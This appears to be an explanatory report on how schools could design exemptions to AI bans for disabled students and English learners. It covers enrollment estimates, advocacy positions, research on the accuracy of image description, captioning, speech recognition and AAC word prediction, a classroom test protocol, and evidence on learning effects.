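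A district can put someone in charge of exemptions for English learners without a change in the law. A student's English-language teacher could meet a parent, with an interpreter, and record which tool the student may use, in which lessons and until when. The end date is important because the student's needs will change quickly, and in a year he may want the tool only for science. But a meeting for every English learner would be slow, and a student who can't follow today's lesson shouldn't have to wait for one. The district could allow an approved translation tool for all English learners from their first day, and hold meetings only for students who need something more.

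### How many students can an exemption reach?

In New York City, an exemption by status could cover more than 300,000 students. This total includes students with disabilities and English learners, with students who are both counted once.

City of New York gives 192,498 school-age special education students in city-run schools for the first four months of fiscal year 2026, which began in July 2025. Its latest count of English learners is 168,000, for fiscal year 2025. Its tables don't show how many students are in both groups, so that part needs an assumption. According to the council testimony, 23.2% of all students had IEPs in 2024–25. If the same share of English learners have one, about 39,000 students are in both groups:

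192,498 + 168,000 − 39,000 ≈ 321,500

That assumption does not change the total much. If 15% of English learners have an IEP, the total is about 335,000, and if 30% do, it is about 310,000. A larger doubt is that the count of English learners appears to include charter schools, which the city does not run. If charter schools have a proportional share of English learners, excluding those students lowers the total to about 303,000.

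City-run schools had 906,200 students in the autumn of 2024. Bamberger (2025), in *Affordability crisis, Trump immigration crackdown drive NYC public school enrollment declines*, reported a fall of close to 22,000 a year later, which leaves roughly 884,000. An exemption based on status could therefore cover a little over a third of them. The moratorium applies only through grade 8. If the proportion is the same in those grades, the exemption could cover more than 200,000 of the nearly 600,000 children under the moratorium. In an average fifth-grade class of 22, that proportion would be seven or eight students.

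The calculation leaves out students who have only a 504 plan. If New York matches the national ratio of 504-only students to IDEA students, they would add up to 40,000.

Many eligible students may never use an AI tool at school. There is no official count of those who do, and the national surveys don't provide a substitute. The Educating All Learners Alliance presents the Center for Democracy and Technology's figure of 73% as the share of students with disabilities who use AI for schoolwork, whereas Education International described it as the share who had held back-and-forth conversations with AI. On either description, the figure includes a teenager who asks a chatbot for homework help, so it doesn't show how many students need AI to read or speak.

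An exemption limited to assistive devices would cover far fewer students. Los Angeles provides such devices to more than 3,000 students, less than 1% of the estimated 378,000 that *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) gives for the district. At the same rate, about 7,000 students in New York would be exempt. This is a rough guide, because it omits translation and the accessibility features built into ordinary laptops. But the gap between 7,000 and 300,000 is so wide that drafters should know which number of students they intend to exempt.

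### Evidence from phone and screen bans

Schools have more experience with exceptions to phone bans than to AI bans. More than 30 states have banned cellphones in school, according to Michigan Public, and some have begun to limit laptops and tablets too.

Alabama's and Tennessee's screen laws grant exemptions by status, with a blanket exemption for students with disability plans, EdSurge reported in May. Tennessee also grants an exemption by use, for literacy and dyslexia screenings. Without it, a child who has no plan might be unable to take the test that could lead to one.

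A written exemption doesn't always work in the classroom. Soraya Martin, the ninth grader with dyslexia mentioned earlier, has several teachers a day, and some can easily miss that her IEP lets her take her phone out of its locked pouch for notes. She also has to ask for the phone in front of her classmates. Her school laptop looks like everyone else's and has built-in speech-to-text, so she can dictate her writing without asking anyone to unlock anything. She told Michigan Public that the technology made her feel she was "not stupid", and she now has straight As for the first time, though her grades don't prove that the software caused the improvement.

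Soraya also wants her phone so that she can call her parents if she has a panic attack. Her permission to take notes doesn't cover that, but an exemption by status would. This is an advantage of the broader design, because students have needs that nobody thought to write down.

A recurring concern is that teachers may not know the rules. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, told EdSurge about a substitute who hasn't read a boy's 504 plan for anxiety and doesn't know that the boy may need to call his mother. Lindsay Jones, who runs the accessible-learning nonprofit CAST, worries that teachers afraid of breaking a new law will take away screens that an IEP prescribes, or that schools will move exempt students to another room.

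Rodrigues fears that some children would "choose to suffer rather than being singled out socially". The evidence so far is thin, mostly advocates' predictions and a few students such as Soraya and the Los Angeles freshman who gave up using music to calm down. Nobody seems to have measured how many students give up an accommodation to avoid attention. The experience with phones may also not fully carry over to AI, because an extra app on a school laptop is much less conspicuous than a phone on a desk in a phone-free school. The district can also set AI permissions through the student's account, so that the right app opens and no teacher has to remember who is exempt. Staff still need a short list of the tools that students may use, because a substitute might otherwise see the app and close the laptop.

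The other recurring problem is students without an IEP or 504 plan. Andrew Kahn of Understood, which supports people with learning differences, pointed out that screen readers and predictive text can help some of them too. NCLD also includes children who are still waiting for a plan. New York newly recommended 38,712 students for special education services in fiscal year 2025, according to the City of New York, and the number in the first four months of the next year was 22% higher than in the same period a year earlier. An exemption tied to a plan would have excluded each of these students until the paperwork was complete.

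### The case for access

Disability advocates disagree more about whether exemptions are enough than about whether to have them. Jones considers a line about assistive technology the bare minimum. Denise Marshall, who heads the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, wants access to be automatic.

NCLD wants every screen restriction to include exceptions for students with disabilities, but it also believes those exceptions threaten inclusion by singling students out. It therefore says that whoever writes a restriction should explain why it does more good than the stigma does harm. This is a fair demand, and it is easy to meet when restricting a general-purpose chatbot in second grade but much harder when restricting a tool that reads a worksheet aloud.

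NCLD wants access to come with safeguards. It calls for thorough vetting of a tool's privacy, accessibility and effectiveness for students with disabilities before schools approve it. It also wants families and students to give informed consent and to be able to opt out.

The Educating All Learners Alliance and New America go further, wanting to move the whole debate "from restriction to access". They still want districts to require suppliers to disclose a model's limitations and potential biases, and to document that the product works with assistive technology. They also want humans to make the final decisions about a disabled student's placement and services. In the alliance's *EALA and New America Release Updated AI Policy Paper* (2026), Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, argued against policies that treat disability as a "special case" to solve later.

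That is right as advice on designing software, since fewer children would need permission if every reading app had good text-to-speech. It is less useful to a district that has already imposed a ban. The girl needs her voice this week, and for now an exemption lets her keep it.

### The case for a pause

Fairplay, a child advocacy group, leads the national campaign for a five-year pause. Its *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), published in April, asked for a halt to all student-facing generative AI through grade 12 and listed no exceptions. It cites concerns about some students who might otherwise be exempt as a reason for the pause. It warns that neurodivergent children face additional risk when they rely on chatbots to develop social skills, and that AI should never replace teachers for vulnerable students.

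The second point is a good one, because a school short of specialist staff could be tempted to count a chatbot as support. Emily Cherkin, one of the statement's writers, made a related argument in *The doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young* (Gioino, 2026), where she compared AI in schools to a hospital that offers children an untested drug and asks parents to trust it. But the statement acknowledges that the long-term research on neurodivergent children has yet to be done. Its warning is about children who practice friendship with chatbots, which is no reason to take away software that reads text aloud. The warning is therefore a better argument against exemption by status than against exemption by use.

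Fairplay later accepted exceptions. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a sample policy for districts to copy, allows a student to use generative AI "in accordance with district policy" if:

- the use follows an IEP or 504 plan;
- it is necessary under accommodations required by state or federal law, including Title II of the ADA; or
- a healthcare provider states in writing that it is necessary to treat a health condition.

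This wording is better than a blanket exemption for anyone with a plan. The sixth grader would get text-to-speech because her IEP calls for it, but it would not entitle her to a chatbot. The reference to Title II helps students who have a right to effective communication but no plan. The phrase "in accordance with district policy" keeps the district's other safeguards in force, if there are any.

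The sample policy also has weak points. Its exception begins by exempting "any products" needed for legally mandated accommodations from the moratorium. Read literally, that could exempt the whole product for every student once one student needs it. The healthcare route requires only a letter, with no team to consider whether a simpler tool would work. A doctor could use it to approve a chatbot for anxiety without speaking to the school.

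The larger gap is that Fairplay does not mention English learners. Its definition of generative AI covers tools that use large language models to produce text, which would include many current translation apps. A separate exception covers AI that is "strictly necessary" for a curriculum objective, but only if students can't meet the objective without it. A school could usually meet the objective by hiring an interpreter, so a ten-year-old who needs translation would probably not qualify, even if the school never provided an interpreter. A lawyer might argue that translation is a "legally mandated accommodation" under civil rights law, but a child's access to his lessons shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

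New York's AI Moratorium Coalition has published less about exceptions. Haimson's petition to the mayor and the chancellor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, mentions none. When the city announced a shorter ban with exceptions in September, coalition member Kyle DeAngelis told Mills Rodrigo that the group was "overall very pleased". Its remaining concerns were about high school pilots, staff use and the lack of measures for evaluating tools. Fairplay's campaign director, David Monahan, was more critical, saying the policy "raises serious concerns", according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026), but he too was pressing for a longer pause. This suggests that the campaigners are not fighting the exemptions, though it doesn't mean they endorse them.

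### Where the two sides actually disagree

Both sides accept that a school must provide what disability law requires, and both want somebody to vet the tools. They disagree mainly about students whom that law doesn't cover. Access advocates want assistive features available to all students, so that nobody stands out or needs a diagnosis. Fairplay would keep generative AI from all students unless the law or the curriculum requires it.

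Whether a tool should be open to the whole class depends on what it does. A tool that reads an assigned page aloud, word for word, carries little of the risk that led to the bans, and giving it to everyone removes the stigma and the wait for a plan. That argument doesn't extend to open-ended chat, because giving a chatbot to 22 children so that one of them feels less conspicuous would expose the other 21 to what the ban was meant to prevent.

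Public statements on these exemptions from organizations run by disabled people are hard to find, though NCLD quotes parents and the Educating All Learners Alliance invited students and disability rights advocates to its meetings. Fairplay's signatories include the Autism Project but no national group run by disabled people, and none whose main work is language access. The New York Immigration Coalition told Chalkbeat in 2023 that caregivers who don't speak English had struggled to get translated IEPs. That was before any AI ban, but it matters for exemptions that work only through a plan, since parents can't easily ask for a tool in a document they can't read. A district drafting an exemption should consult groups run by disabled people and groups that work on language access before it settles the wording, because they represent some of the people most affected and may well disagree with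 the advocates who have spoken so far.

### A rule that uses both

The most workable exemption sorts tools by function first, and asks about the individual student only when the function carries enough risk to justify it. A district could start from something like this:

| Function | Who may use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a set text aloud without changing it | Every student | The district, once |
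| Turns the student's own speech into text | Every student, except where the lesson is handwriting or spelling | The district, with the teacher for those lessons |
| Translates lessons and worksheets | Every English learner, and former English learners who ask | The district approves the tool; the language teacher adjusts its use |
| Predicts words or phrases for a student who can't speak | Students who need it to communicate | The IEP or 504 team |
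| Summarizes or simplifies a text | Students for whom the original is out of reach | The IEP or 504 team, or the language teacher |
| Holds an open-ended conversation | No one by status alone | The IEP or 504 team, for a stated purpose |

In the rows near the top, exemptions depend almost entirely on the use, so the district needs no list of exempt students. These exemptions would also help students like those Kahn described, who benefit from a tool but have no plan. Further down, exemptions depend more on the individual student, and fewer students qualify. The district still has to test each tool. If a product performs several of these functions, it should get the strictest treatment that applies to any feature the district can't switch off. If that would take away a student's only means of communication, the team has to find her an alternative first.

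A child waiting for a plan needs an interim decision. The principal could approve a tool from the district's vetted list for 60 days on a teacher's recommendation, and extend the approval if the evaluation runs late. Otherwise, a girl who transfers in October with a speech device and no local paperwork could spend her first weeks at the new school unable to talk to anyone.

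## Testing AI that sees, hears or speaks for a disabled person

After a district decides which tools an exemption covers, someone has to test whether they work for the students who will rely on them. This is hard mainly because the person who needs a tool is often the least able to notice its mistakes. There is no easy way for a blind student to tell that an app has misread a number on a label, or for a deaf student to tell that captions have dropped the word "not". The boy with the translation app has the same problem, although translation also needs its own checks.

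Adults who use these tools have found ways to check them. Blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools when the stakes were high, as with medication labels. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught an error in a measurement task because they already knew something about the subject.

Users don't always recognize a tool's errors. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research on blind and low-vision people who used a recognition tool. When they believed its output, they were almost as certain of the wrong answers as of the right ones. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed minor errors on their own camera work rather than the model. A child usually has less background knowledge to check an answer against. Her opinion is essential for learning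 whether she finds a tool useful, but to find the errors she missed, someone has to compare the output with an answer they already know.

### Image description

A blind student takes a photo, and a multimodal model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) describes it. She can ask follow-up questions, such as how long to heat the soup in the photo. The model draws on what is likely as well as what is in the photo, so its mistakes tend to sound plausible. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists three kinds of mistake. The model can invent something that isn't there, misread something that is ("6mg" for "8mg"), or leave out something important, such as the warning on a medicine bottle.

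*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from daily life. Twenty blind or low-vision adults spent two weeks in late 2024 using an app that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to resemble popular commercial ones. Participants photographed whatever they wanted to know about, asked questions and rated the results. This produced 551 diary entries, which the researchers checked against the photos.

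About 92% of the first descriptions contained no false detail, and the average score was 2.91 out of 3. But the researchers had told the model to keep these descriptions to one sentence, and the score counted only false details, not missing ones. "A bottle of medicine" would earn full marks even though it leaves out the dose.

The follow-up answers were much worse. The study reports that 22.2% were incorrect, and it is worth seeing exactly what that figure measures. Participants asked 626 questions. The researchers set aside 77 that nobody could have answered from the photo, which left 549. The app gave a wholly or partly false answer to 122 of those:

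122 ÷ 549 = 22.2%

The app left 81 of the 549 questions unanswered because it refused, ignored the question or had a technical failure. Of its 468 answers, 26% contained something false. For questions about text and graphics, the most common kind, the share was 46% (54 of 118 answers). Typical errors were a wrong cooking time, a wrong address, or 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. In one entry, a man asked the app whether his cheese had blue mold, and it reported none, although a friend nearby could see the mold.

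GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones are far more capable, so these error rates shouldn't be taken as today's. Comparable diary studies of newer models are hard to find. The contrast between descriptions and details is still useful for designing tests. A school that checks an app by asking "What is this?" will overestimate its accuracy, because the errors that could hurt a student are in the numbers and the small print.

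Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people who rarely encounter errors have less reason to look for them. In an earlier diary study by the same team, which used older captioning software, only 32% of descriptions were fully accurate, and users were skeptical.

Testers should count refusals as failures, but separately from wrong answers. The app read one participant's salary letter aloud in full but refused to read names or addresses in other people's mail. A student who gets a refusal knows that she has no answer, but she may then have to show a private letter to someone else.

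#### Comparing several descriptions

Chen and colleagues tried to help blind users spot errors themselves. Their system had three models describe the same image three times each, then combined the nine descriptions and pointed out where they disagreed. Fifteen blind participants, some with light perception, looked for unreliable claims about nine images the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Participants heard a single description for some images, a list of all nine descriptions for others, and the combined version for the rest.

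With one description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image. With the version that combined nine descriptions, they flagged 2.62, or 4.9 times as many. These figures include statements of opinion and false alarms, which rose from 5 to 13. But participants also correctly identified more claims as false or speculative, 91 compared with 18. Part of that improvement may have come from nine descriptions containing more mistakes than one.

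When participants had only one description, they mostly judged it by how detailed it was and whether it used cautious language. One participant trusted the description of a chart because it contained no "perhaps", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. With several descriptions, nearly everyone looked for disagreements between them. This is a better way to spot errors, but it is imperfect. One participant distrusted a correct detail because only some models had mentioned it. Three models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is a reasonable check on the color of a shirt, but not on the dose of a medicine.

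#### Checking what the user understood

A description can be accurate and still leave out what the student needs. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, had ten blind or low-vision people listen to descriptions of three-dimensional models and rebuild them in modeling clay. Researchers played the AI and read the descriptions from scripts, so software errors could not affect the results. Participants got a good general impression of the objects but didn't learn enough to specify changes to them, because they didn't know which features to ask about.

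The clay let the researchers see what each participant had understood, which a satisfaction rating can't do. Schools can do the same cheaply. If an app describes a geometry diagram, the student can rebuild it with wax sticks, or answer the questions her classmates answer from the printed version.

### Speech recognition and captions

Deaf students read captions produced by speech recognition software, and students with a speech disability may use the same software to dictate or to make themselves understood. Most systems were trained mainly on typical speech, so they are less accurate for a student who has cerebral palsy, for instance.

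The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*. It compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of what word error rate leaves out. A speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which gets one of the five words wrong, an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which substitutes one word and omits another, an error rate of 40%. A student would get an answer with the second transcript but not the first, even though the second has twice the error rate.

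This problem mostly evens out across many sentences. Zheng and colleagues also scored how well 29 leading systems preserved meaning, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order as they did on word error rate. Word error rate is therefore a reasonable way to choose between products, but a poor way to judge whether a system preserves the meaning of one student's messages.

#### Speech that software finds hard to understand

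The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which progressively weakens the muscles). It then runs competitions to build systems that recognize the recorded speech. In the first, the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for the best freely available model the organizers tested without extra training. The organizers scored the teams only on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data.

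About three-quarters of the recordings in that competition came from people with Parkinson's disease. The second competition has a much better balance of conditions. Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted it for this year's program. Its main measure is the *character error rate*, the share of characters that are wrong. The project chose this measure because it matches human judgments better.

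Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, describe one company's entry. Its character error rate was 7.81%, about half that of the official baseline. Its word error rate was 11.69%, worse than that of the first competition's winner. One likely reason is the harder mix of speakers.

The overall score also covers an enormous range. Nguyen and colleagues grouped new speakers by how well a standard recognizer understood them, and tested a public model before and after training it further on recordings of people with speech disabilities. These are the character error rates on new sentences:

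| How hard the speaker was for a standard recognizer | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The extra training helped the last group most, but the model still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether such systems are usable in practice with the remaining error rates, and they advise against replacing human communication partners with them.

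*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) found the same range in products that a school might buy. It tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The leading services got only 1–2% of words wrong for people with mild speech impairment, but every service got more than half wrong for people with severe impairment.

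Two people in the severe group had average error rates of 49% and 78%, so even a result for "severe cerebral palsy" wouldn't have predicted how well the software worked for a particular person. Some of the AI models also switched to other languages, but did so less when instructed to transcribe the English word for word. A school could easily overlook such an instruction and conclude that the software can't understand the student.

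Published tests leave out speech that matters in a classroom. Alsayegh and Masood excluded utterances of one or two words, but a student's most important messages may be "no", "stop" and "toilet". Most of the research also concerns adults, and children's speech is a separate problem. DrivenData's competition to recognize children's speech, *On Top of Pasketti*, produced models with less than half the error rate of the best earlier model.

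A demonstration can also make a tool look better than it is. For new speakers, the model that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed had an error rate of 2.6% on sentences from its training data and 6.4% on new ones. The familiar sentences were often short commands, which explains part of the gap. Even so, a school shouldn't test with the supplier's sample phrases or sentences the student recorded during setup. A better test is to give the student a picture or a task that the listener can't see, let her say what she wants about it, and ask the listener to work out her message from the transcript alone.

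#### Captions for deaf students

Captions have to be accurate and arrive in time. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) showed clips of live American television to 216 adults who regularly use captions, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. The viewers rated the broadcasters' captions and automatic ones, with and without a delay, on a scale of 1 to 7.

The automatic captions had about half the word error rate of the broadcast captions (17% against 34%), but when neither had any delay, viewers rated them almost the same, at 5.20 and 5.09. Word error rate also predicted viewers' ratings much less well for automatic captions, with a correlation of −0.39 compared with −0.69 for broadcast captions, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many errors in the automatic captions involved missing speaker labels, punctuation and proper names. Word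 error rate excludes the first two and counts a wrong name the same as any other wrong word.

Delay lowered ratings more than the choice between broadcast and automatic captions did. Broadcast captions arrived about eight seconds late on average, which cut their rating from 5.09 to 3.66. A two-second delay cut the rating of automatic captions only from 5.20 to 4.81. In class, a student whose captions are eight seconds late is still reading the question when someone else answers it.

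These were television clips, and viewers rated their own understanding instead of taking a quiz. A school can run a better test by recording part of a real lesson, including some discussion between students. A hearing person writes an exact transcript and marks the caption errors that change the meaning, such as a wrong number, a missing "not" or a comment with no sign of who made it. The deaf student answers a few questions about the lesson from the captions alone, and a hearing classmate answers the same questions for comparison.

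The test should use the finished captions, because some products pass the raw transcript through a language model to tidy it up. A model that doesn't receive the audio may replace a correct but unusual word with a more likely one. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) concludes that the overall word error rate hides these errors. The captions could become more accurate on average and still lose the chemical names the student needs for the exam.

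### Communication devices that suggest words

The girl who talks through her tablet knows what she meant to say, which gives her one advantage over the blind and deaf students, but correcting the software takes her time and effort.

Specialists call her kind of device *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC). Other users operate theirs by touch or with a switch. Newer systems can suggest whole sentences, sometimes from a few keywords, instead of only completing phrases.

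The reason for having AI speak for a disabled person is speed. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary speech at more than 150 words a minute and some text-based devices at about 2. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) gives 12 to 18 words a minute as typical for users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). A ten-word sentence takes 50 seconds at 12 words a minute and five minutes at 2.

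Measured gains in typing speed are worthwhile but don't close that gap. Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a system with two people with ALS, who typed abbreviations with their eyes while a language model expanded them into sentences. The two participants wrote 29–60% faster than without it. A 60% gain would take someone from 12 words a minute to about 19. Prediction also saves effort, which can matter as much as time to someone who tires after a few sentences. But a wrong prediction wastes time and effort, because the user has to notice it, delete it and start again.

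#### Whose message is it?

Suppose the girl selects "I don't want" and the tablet offers "I don't want any more, thank you," when she meant that she didn't want to sit next to a particular boy. She will probably reject that suggestion, but the closer a suggestion comes to what she meant, the more tempting it is to accept, even though it may not be quite what she would have said. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which some AAC users gave up some authorship to reply faster. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research showing that AI writing aids can change the meaning of a text as well as its style.

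Software that learns from a user's own messages should sound more like that user. Weinberg and colleagues tested this with their lead author, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He recorded his messages for seven months, the team trained a model on them, and he then used its suggestions every day for three months. The model imitated his multicultural way of talking well. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes while recording, and he later removed other expressions that he didn't want the model to reproduce, so it imitated a better-behaved version of him. It also sometimes suggested intimate details in conversations where they were inappropriate.

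This is the experience of one adult who designed the tool himself and types on a full keyboard. Still, a ten-year-old who knows that teachers can read her messages has at least as much reason to censor herself. A school that wants to study her messages should do so for a short, agreed period and then delete them.

Frisch and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether an AAC system produces what its user means. Researchers can let people write their own messages instead of copying set phrases, and record how often they accept, edit or reject a suggestion. They can ask users afterwards to rate how well each message matched what they wanted to say. They can also check whether a message achieved its purpose, and whether the system can produce unusual words such as names.

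An acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the girl accepts nine suggestions out of ten, the software may be predicting her well, or she may be too tired to correct it. One way to find out which is to tell her that some suggestions will be deliberately wrong and see whether she rejects them. The school should also confirm that she can write a message with prediction switched off, however slowly, so that she can say things the software doesn't predict.

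These tests can protect the girl as well as check the tool. Frisch and colleagues warn that people may wrongly assume the AI is controlling the message. If a teacher doubts that a complaint is really hers, evidence that she reliably rejects wrong suggestions is a good answer.

### Facilitated communication

Schools once adopted a communication method without checking who was writing the messages. In *facilitated communication*, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia, and Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, popularized it in the United States around 1990. People whom professionals had considered severely intellectually disabled seemed to produce fluent sentences, schoolwork and poetry. Many parents believed they were hearing from their child for the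 first time. Some of the messages accused family members of sexual abuse, and authorities separated some families as a result.

In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested who was choosing the words when 12 autistic people typed with the support of nine facilitators at a residential center in New York State. In the key condition, the client and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other couldn't see, and the client typed its name with the facilitator's support. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. When they differed, the typed answer never correctly named the client's picture, and it sometimes named the facilitator's. The facilitators were choosing the words, apparently without knowing it.

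Supporters replied that the test itself caused the failure. They said that being formally tested made clients anxious and feel doubted, and that some autistic people have trouble naming things on demand. They also cited Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), which gave 43 students repeated practice over several weeks and reported that some could type words their facilitators hadn't seen. Critics questioned the controls in that study, and later reviews of the controlled research found no good evidence that the disabled people had composed the messages. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association advised against using the method.

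The supporters were right that a fair test uses familiar people, allows practice and takes place over several days, because a frightened child may fail to name a picture she knows. Anxiety might stop her from typing "key", but it doesn't explain why the typed answers matched a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

The comparison with AI holds in two ways. First, something other than the user can supply fluent words, and the people around her badly want to believe the words are hers. Second, the same kind of test works. A tester gives her information the helper doesn't have and checks whether it reaches someone else.

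The girl's case differs from facilitated communication in who controls the device. She selects words with her own eyes, and nobody holds her arm. She can also use the tablet without prediction, and it can record which words she chose and which it suggested. A facilitator's influence left no such record. Facilitated communication is therefore no reason to doubt people who operate an AAC device independently, and treating it as one would be a serious injustice.

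Some newer designs weaken this distinction. Frisch and colleagues describe systems that could guess what the user wants to say by listening to the conversation or using a camera. A tablet that has heard the teacher's question can suggest a good answer whether or not the girl knows it. A tester should therefore keep the picture out of the camera's view and make sure nobody names it aloud.

Passing the picture test can show that the girl is able to get her own information across, but not that every sentence she accepts is exactly what she meant. So she also needs the chance to look back over her messages and say which ones were wrong.

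### A test protocol

A school can run the following test in two or three short sessions. The district should already have vetted the product's privacy and general quality, so this test covers only whether the product works for this student. If she depends on it to communicate, she keeps it during the test.

1. **Choose real tasks.** The student, her family and her teachers list about 20 things she will use the tool for, such as reading a worksheet, following a class discussion or telling the nurse where it hurts. They mark the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm.
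2. **Find an independent checker.** This person knows the right answer to each task and writes it down beforehand, but doesn't help during the task. It should not be the supplier or the person who chose the product. For messages that the student composes herself, the checker gives her a picture or fact to pass on to a listener who hasn't seen it.
3. **Test under normal conditions.** The student uses her own device and settings, in the room where she will need them, with the usual noise and lighting. The tasks should include new sentences, names and numbers, and one or two that the tool can't do, such as reading a badly blurred page. A good tool will report that it can't read the page instead of guessing.
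4. **Ask before correcting.** After each task, the student says what she understood, or whether the message was what she meant, and how sure she is. Only then does the checker give the right answer.
5. **Record what happened.** The checker marks each result as correct, wrong and noticed, wrong and unnoticed, or no answer, and notes how long it took.
6. **Compare it with the alternative.** The student does some similar tasks the way she would without the tool, for example with a human reader, or with prediction switched off.
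7. **Decide task by task.** The team approves the tool for the tasks it does well and names a backup for the others.

The most important number is how many errors the user doesn't notice. Suppose a blind tenth grader tries a reading app on 20 tasks, and it gets 16 right. She notices one of the four errors but misses two misread page numbers and a wrong amount of acid in a chemistry experiment. The team could reasonably let her use the app for ordinary reading and have a sighted person confirm quantities in the laboratory. They would not have reached that decision from the overall score of 80%.

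Twenty tasks will expose a tool that fails often, but they can't rule out a rare, dangerous error. The team should have a person check anything where a mistake could be dangerous, such as medication, even if the tool passes every task. The team should also repeat a few tasks after a major software update or a change in the student's speech, vision or hearing, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

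## Judging whether AI support helps exempted students learn

Even an accurate tool can leave a student learning less. If the boy with the translation app gets a perfect Spanish version of every English sentence, he may follow all his lessons but read English no better in June than in October. Schools restrict AI largely because they worry it will do the thinking that students are supposed to practice.

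Hamsa Bastani, a Wharton professor who co-authored the best-known experiment on the question, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a "crutch" may never build fundamental skills. The word fits exempted students poorly, because some people need crutches. A girl with a broken leg can use them to get to algebra class without harming her algebra, and they would get in the way only during exercises meant to strengthen her leg. By the same analogy, AI support would hinder an exempted student's learning only when it replaces practice of the skill being taught.

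### Removing a barrier or replacing a skill

AI support *removes a barrier* unless it takes over what the lesson is teaching, in which case it *replaces a skill*. Special educators similarly distinguish an accommodation, which changes how a student accesses the material, from a modification, which changes what the school expects the student to learn.

The sixth grader with dyslexia has text-to-speech in her plan, so in science the app reads her a chapter on why some volcanoes explode and others only leak lava. She still has to follow the explanation, remember it and use it to answer the questions. Without the app, she would spend the period turning letters into words, and her teacher would learn more from her answers about her reading than about what she knows of volcanoes.

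An hour later, in reading class, the students are practicing long, unfamiliar words. If the app reads "catastrophic" aloud before she has tried to work it out, it has done the exercise for her.

But whether text-to-speech gets in the way of learning depends on the lesson, not the name of the class. The next week, the same reading class discusses why a character in a novel lies to her brother. That lesson teaches interpretation, so the student can listen to the novel and still do all the work. A rule that allowed text-to-speech "except in reading class" would shut her out of the discussion. The teacher needs to ask whether a student using the tool still has to practice the skill the lesson teaches.

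| Tool | Removes a barrier | Replaces the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text aloud | Science chapter | Practice in reading words |
| Turns speech into text | History essay | Spelling or handwriting practice |
| Translates | Math word problem | English reading exercise |
| Suggests phrases | Class discussion | Exercise in building sentences |
| Drafts paragraphs | Instructions for a model the student designed, in a lesson about design | Nearly any writing assignment |

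The line is harder to draw for an English learner. The boy's limited English keeps him from understanding science, but he also learns much of his English in science and his other classes, where he spends more of the day than with his language teacher. Translating the whole worksheet would help him understand the science but give him less practice in English. One compromise is to translate the explanation, keep the English terms beside it, and have him try a short passage in English before he sees the Spanish. He should also need less translation as the year goes on, whereas the sixth grader may reasonably use text-to-speech for science for the rest of her life.

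### What happens when students practice with AI

Good evidence supports the fear behind the restrictions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes a field experiment with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, who practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. One group had ordinary access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Another used a tutoring version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

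During practice, the students with ordinary access solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and those with the tutoring version solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. On the exam, the group with ordinary access scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which scored about the same as the tutoring group.

The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but students did no better on the exam even though they got more than twice as many practice answers right. A student's scores while using a tool are therefore very poor evidence of what she has learned. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which gives a student even less reason to work through a problem herself.

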